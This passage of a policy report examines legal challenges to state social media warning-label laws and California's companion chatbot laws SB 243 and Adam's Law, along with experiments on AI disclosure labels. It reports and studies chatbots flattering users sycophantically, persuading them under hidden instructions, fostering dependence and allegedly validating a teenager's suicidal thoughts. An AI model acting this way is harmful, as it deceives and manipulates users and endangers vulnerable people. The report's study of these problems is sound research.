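Colorado gave its fullest answer in the Attorney General's *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026), dated 14 August. The state's lawyers argued that what a company tells customers about its own product is commercial speech, even when the product is itself a form of expression. They wrote that if a newspaper used paper that caught fire on sunny tables, a fire warning would not interfere with its journalism. They also distinguished Colorado's notice, which concerns time spent on the platform, from the video game labels for sexual content that another appeals court had rejected. They added that if the research is equivocal, a platform could say so in its notice.

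The newspaper analogy fits some of the alleged harms better than others. Lost sleep resembles the flammable paper because it depends on how long teenagers stay online, not on what they see. Poor body image arises partly from the pictures and posts themselves, so a warning about it is closer to a warning about speech.

Colorado's lawyers offered a sample notice for YouTube to show that a lawful one was possible. It reads "Time for a break?" and adds that research shows sleep can improve mental and physical health. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and YouTube already sends bedtime reminders to users it knows are under 18, unless they turn them off. But the sample is a break reminder rather than a health warning, since it does not mention social media, let alone link it to harm. It is also hard to see how it would teach anyone about the developing brain, as the statute requires. Colorado's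 best example of a lawful notice therefore left out most of what Murthy had asked for.

The state did not argue on appeal that its law could survive strict scrutiny, so it had to persuade the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado, that the notice was commercial speech. Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, before the court ruled, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by WLF, a legal foundation that had filed a brief against the law. WLF gave no reason for the decision, and the state does not appear to have published one. The appeal might have produced the first appellate ruling on these laws. The injunction remains in force.

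### Minnesota, California and New York

In January 2026 a NetChoice spokeswoman told Ratnam that the group had no immediate plans to sue the other three states, but by mid-November it had sued all three.

NetChoice (2026) filed *NetChoice v. Ellison*, its case against Minnesota's law, on 29 April. The law's warning is like a cigarette label in that adults see it as well as children (Grande, 2026, *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate*). Unlike a smoker, who can ignore the label, a Minnesotan would have to acknowledge the warning to use the platform, which makes the burden on speech heavier than in Colorado. Including adults also makes the law harder to defend as a way to protect children, the interest that Martínez accepted.

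Minnesota's law was on hold as of 1 July 2026, according to Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026). The state had asked the court in June to dismiss the case. It asked again in August, when Attorney General Keith Ellison argued that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). The judge is not known to have ruled since.

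California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. NetChoice's challenge, filed in Los Angeles, became public in late October when Bilyk (2026) reported it in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*. Calvert (2026) argues in *The Right Not to Speak* that California and the other states are making platforms convey "subjective government warnings" and will probably lose.

California has a stronger case than Colorado that its message is purely factual, because its text accurately reports what Surgeon General Murthy said. Attributing the claim to him may not be enough, though. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, rejected a state cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. California had offered a version that attributed the finding to the World Health Organization's cancer agency and added that the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed.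 The court still considered the warning misleading because so many regulators had found no cancer risk.

The size of California's warning could also count against it. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill at least 20% of certain advertisements, because a warning that large could drown out the advertiser's message. California's warning fills 25% of the screen at first and 75% later. Unlike a billboard warning, the pop-up lasts only seconds, but California will still find it harder than Colorado to describe its notice as a light burden.

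NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026. It cited the Colorado injunction in support, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. One district judge's ruling does not bind another, so a New York judge could read the same precedents differently and decide that a health notice is commercial speech. As of early December 2026, platforms do not appear to have shown users any warnings under the four laws.

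### Whether the warnings would work

Because no state warning has yet appeared, researchers have had to test mock-ups. In September 2026 Anna Grummon and colleagues published an experiment with 1,012 young people, about half aged 13 to 17 and the rest 18 to 29. According to Stanford, participants saw 15 messages in random order, each laid out to look like part of an Instagram page. They rated how much each message discouraged them from using social media and raised their awareness of the harms. Most of the messages were health warnings on topics such as sleep, body image, depression and addiction. The researchers also included California's warning text, a suggestion to take a break similar to one on TikTok, and a control message about seatbelts.

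Participants rated every warning above the control, but this is a weak test because the control was a message about seatbelts, which gave no reason to leave Instagram. A more informative comparison is with the suggestion to take a break, which every warning that named a health effect outperformed, except the one about addiction. Warnings about depression, anxiety and mental health in general scored highest, and teenagers and young adults responded similarly. California's text did about as well as the other health warnings, although it is longer and more complicated. Thomas Robinson, the senior researcher, said his team would not have written it that way, but that its drafters meant it to withstand legal scrutiny.

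The messages that young people rate highest are about depression and anxiety. Scientists disagree most about cause on these topics, and a court is most likely to find warnings about them controversial. Colorado's sample notice would be much easier to defend, but it resembles the suggestion to take a break, which young people rated lower.

The experiment measured ratings rather than use, and a warning can change attitudes without changing habits, as it did in the San Diego cigarette trial. Participants who rate how discouraging a warning is right after reading it may also guess what the researchers want to hear. Grummon acknowledges that the next step is to test whether warnings reduce use, and that a pop-up may work differently from a label that stays on a product.

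Rachel Rodgers, a psychologist at Northeastern University, doubts that they will reduce it. She told Ratnam that teenagers probably already know that heavy use may be harmful, and that telling people about a danger does little to help them regulate their behaviour. In her view, other measures, such as limits on where people could smoke, helped cigarette labels work. She also pointed to a 2017 French law that required labels on advertisements with digitally altered models. People still compared themselves with the models. This is limited evidence against Murthy's proposal, because the French labels disclosed the alteration but did not warn viewers that looking at the picture could harm them. Her point about teenagers' existing knowledge applies directly, although the Stanford participants reported that the warnings made them more aware of the harms.

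States have so far achieved more by suing Meta than by requiring warning labels. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay over $17 billion and make child-safety changes to Instagram and Facebook, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). The deal cut short a trial in a case that 29 states brought in 2023, and Colorado alone will receive nearly $615 million, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado will get nearly $615M as Meta reaches $17B settlement with states* (2026). The changes reportedly include limits on young people's use but no warning labels.

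## California's SB 243 and the test of chatbot disclosures, 2025 to 2026

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, so its notices are already mandatory, unlike the social media warnings. Most of the notices tell users that the chatbot is an AI or suggest that they take a break. Only one resembles the health warning that Murthy proposed, but it does not mention any harm.

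### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or business tasks, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither form relationships nor tend to stir emotions.

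Trade groups led by TechNet complained that this wording would cover general-purpose chatbots, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a social need. They were probably right about its reach. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it does not depend on how a company markets its product. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), also counts ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots.

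The law's notices differ in audience and purpose:

| Message | Who must see it | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is artificial and not human | Any user, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | Not specified | AI-identity disclosure |
| The user is interacting with AI | Users the operator knows are minors | Not specified | AI-identity disclosure |
| Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing use | Break reminder and AI-identity disclosure |
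| Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors | All users | Not specified, but it must be on the app or website | Suitability notice |
| Contact details for crisis services | Users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | When they do so | Referral to help |

The suitability notice resembles a health warning because it implies that the product could be bad for someone. But it is closer to a film rating than to a cigarette label because it does not mention depression, dependence or any other harm. The words "may" and "some" make the notice hard to dispute and leave a parent little to act on.

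The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, nevertheless thought the notice unconstitutional. In the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the group objects that the notice assumes all companion chatbots pose risks to minors, when the risk depends on how a company builds each one. Judge Martínez made a related point about Colorado's warning, which concerned social media in general rather than a particular product. The AI-identity disclosure avoids this problem because it states a fact about the chatbot the user is talking to. The committee's staff expected courts to uphold that disclosure under the lenient Zauderer test.

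Besides requiring notices, SB 243 bars operators from letting a chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and publish its details. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought a missing notice would not be enough for a lawsuit unless it led to real harm, such as a mental health crisis after a chatbot failed to refer the user to help.

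### What the Legislature dropped

The July 2025 draft was much stronger. It required a notice that the chatbot was AI, shown to every user at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. Operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging people to use them more. The draft also called for independent audits and annual counts of how often a chatbot itself had brought up suicide.

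Amendments on 4 September 2025 removed or narrowed several of SB 243's requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) records that they limited the general disclosure to cases where users would be misled, kept the three-hourly notice only for known minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. They also removed the ban on engagement rewards. The Tech Oversight Project then withdrew its support for the bill, warning that the weakened version could give parents and users "a false sense of protection". The same year, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), it would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions.

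SB 243 does not appear to have grown out of Murthy's proposal. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, based his case for the bill on a Florida teenager's suicide and on experts' view that companion chatbots are "uniquely addictive". Neither the Judiciary Committee's analysis nor the September analysis mentions Murthy or tobacco. The committee's staff cited as precedent a 2018 California law against bots that hide what they are to sell something or sway a vote. The AI-identity disclosure therefore comes from rules against deception, whereas cigarette warnings tell buyers about harms they may not know of from a product they already recognize.

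### The evidence of harm

The evidence that companion chatbots harm people comes mostly from lawsuits, interviews and surveys. Families have sued over the deaths of Sewell Setzer, 14, who discussed suicide with a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, 16, whose suicidal thoughts ChatGPT allegedly validated. These cases show that a chatbot can respond dangerously to someone in crisis, but not how often this happens or whether the teenager would otherwise have lived. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked whether the user loved him. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance, quotes a user who had a panic attack when the site was unavailable. Such accounts show how dependence can feel, but not how common it is. In a survey of 1,000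 ChatGPT users, the few who treated it as a companion reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek one out. Roughly half of teenagers have used companion chatbots, according to the Assembly privacy committee, whose analysis also describes benefits such as comfort and conversation without judgement. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, which for a teenager could mean talking to a friend or to nobody. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes the earlier research as "valuable but fragmented", and there is less of it than there is on social media.

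### Other disclosure rules, and California's second law

New York's companion law goes further than SB 243 by requiring repeated notices for adults as well as minors. During long conversations, operators must tell users at least every three hours that the companion is not human and "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. By that month, American state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills.

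SB 243 does not appear to have drawn a court challenge or a reported enforcement case. Industry groups argued in mid-2026 that it should not be amended because it had "not yet been fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". Governor Gavin Newsom nonetheless signed SB 1119, which replaced part of SB 243, on 10 September 2026. The new law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

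Adam's Law deletes SB 243's notices to known minors but keeps the suitability notice. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From 1 July 2027, operators that allow children must give them usage reminders and disclose that the chatbot is an AI, repeating this disclosure during long sessions, though the law sets no interval. By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day with any one operator, and only a parent can change those limits. So a child on the default settings would never reach the third hour, when SB 243's reminder was due. The old notices lapse on 1 January 2027, apparently leaving a six-month gap before the new ones start.

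The new law restores much of what the Legislature cut in 2025, including independent audits, but only to protect children. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. That last rule addresses a weakness of any notice on a chatbot. Unlike a cigarette, a companion chatbot can contradict its own label, for example by telling a user for hours that it loves them while a banner identifies it as software.

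### Two experiments on disclosure

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had legislation such as SB 243 in mind when they wrote *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people recruited online each discussed a real conflict from their lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

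Participants saw one of three banners, or none, throughout the eight-turn conversation. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human", which is close to SB 243's wording. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them "even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and said whether they meant to apologise, make amends or change.

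The AI-identity disclosure had no detectable effect on any of these measures. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and willingness to use it again (−0.15 and −0.11). They did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and flattery may work through those feelings. Participants' belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 and 0.09, and their intention to repair the relationship hardly changed; none of these changes was distinguishable from chance.

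The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these numbers support. For the strongest warning, the uncertainty range around the change in self-righteousness runs from −0.20 to 0.02, which includes reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect of interest the researchers had chosen in advance. The estimated fall of 0.09 is not much smaller than the 0.11 fall in the chatbot's perceived objectivity, which they counted as a real effect. The experiment rules out a large benefit from the warnings, but a small one remains possible. Every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the researchers relied on earlier work as evidence that it had an influence a warning could reduce.

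*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a different kind of disclosure. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. One group saw no label. Another saw a card for at least ten seconds and then a constant banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide that goal, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions.

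Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. After adjusting for participants' starting views and differences between issues, the researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose cut the shift to 6.3 points. Participants who knew the purpose silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

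The AI label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards, probably because it gave them no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to an AI. If users of companion apps are equally aware, SB 243's general disclosure requirement will seldom apply, since it depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human.

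It is less clear why disclosing persuasive intent worked when a warning about flattery did not. The disclosure reduced persuasion by the equivalent of d = 0.25, an effect outside the range consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' results. The disclosure was definite and specific, whereas the flattery warning said "may" and referred to users in general. People may also give up a new opinion about tax policy more easily than the belief that they treated a friend well.

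Companion chatbots could not simply use the successful label. They usually have no single position to promote, and they may flatter people because of their training rather than a written instruction that a company could quote. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the reliability of an intent disclosure depends on the honesty of the company that supplies it, and that people may get used to it.

Neither experiment included minors or people with a long attachment to a particular chatbot, and neither tested a break reminder or a suitability notice. Their results are evidence against the assumption that telling adults they are talking to an AI makes them more resistant in a short conversation, but they provide little guidance about a 14-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months. The nearest evidence on break reminders is the Stanford study, in which young people rated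 a suggestion to take a break below most health warnings.

### Could reminders make things worse?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeated reminders might harm the people they are meant to protect. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite studies showing that people become attached to chatbot companions even though they already know the companions are not human. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. Reminding an isolated person that their one source of support is not a person may worsen their loneliness. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot.

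The claim about distress is plausible. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant described feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there was no one else. The claim that reminders would deepen attachment is weaker. If users already know that the chatbot is an AI and confide in it for that reason, it is unclear why a reminder would make them confide more. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have not tested either effect, and they call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

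That question matters because other researchers give opposite advice. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suspect that reminders do the most harm when a lonely user is seeking support. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, suggests that companion AI may need reminders during emotionally charged exchanges. An opinion article in Undark (2025) likewise describes frequent reminders in sensitive conversations as a basic duty, along with routing people at risk to human support. A fixed three-hour timer follows neither approach because it runs regardless of what the user is talking about.

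There is still a good case for AI-identity disclosure as a minimum. People are entitled to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change their behaviour, and a few mistake a chatbot for a person. The September analysis of SB 243 describes a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person before he took his own life. A single clear notice costs little and is easy to defend in court. These reasons support telling people once, and answering truthfully when they ask, more strongly than they support repeating the notice to someone who already knows. They give lawmakers no reason to treat the notice as protection against dependence.

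### Alternatives to disclosure

In Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), the law professor Gaia Bernstein treats companion chatbots as a public health problem and looks to product recalls as an alternative to bans. A recall withdraws a dangerous product, as regulators did with the planes and dairy foods in Murthy's essay. Recalls partly suit chatbots, because a company can change or withdraw software for every user at once. But someone would have to decide which defects justify a recall, and the existing evidence makes that easier for a chatbot that encourages suicide than for one that people use too much.

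*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, advises against relying on warning labels to educate users about harm. It recommends parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and an optional device setting that parents could use to tell apps that the user is a child. It opposes age checks for everyone and time limits set by law, and it warns lawmakers not to scapegoat sycophancy.

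Adam's Law follows some of this advice and rejects the rest. It requires parental controls and a crisis protocol, but it also sets default time limits and makes operators either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. Operators must also take reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose results give some support to the flattery requirement, also recommend changing how the models behave.
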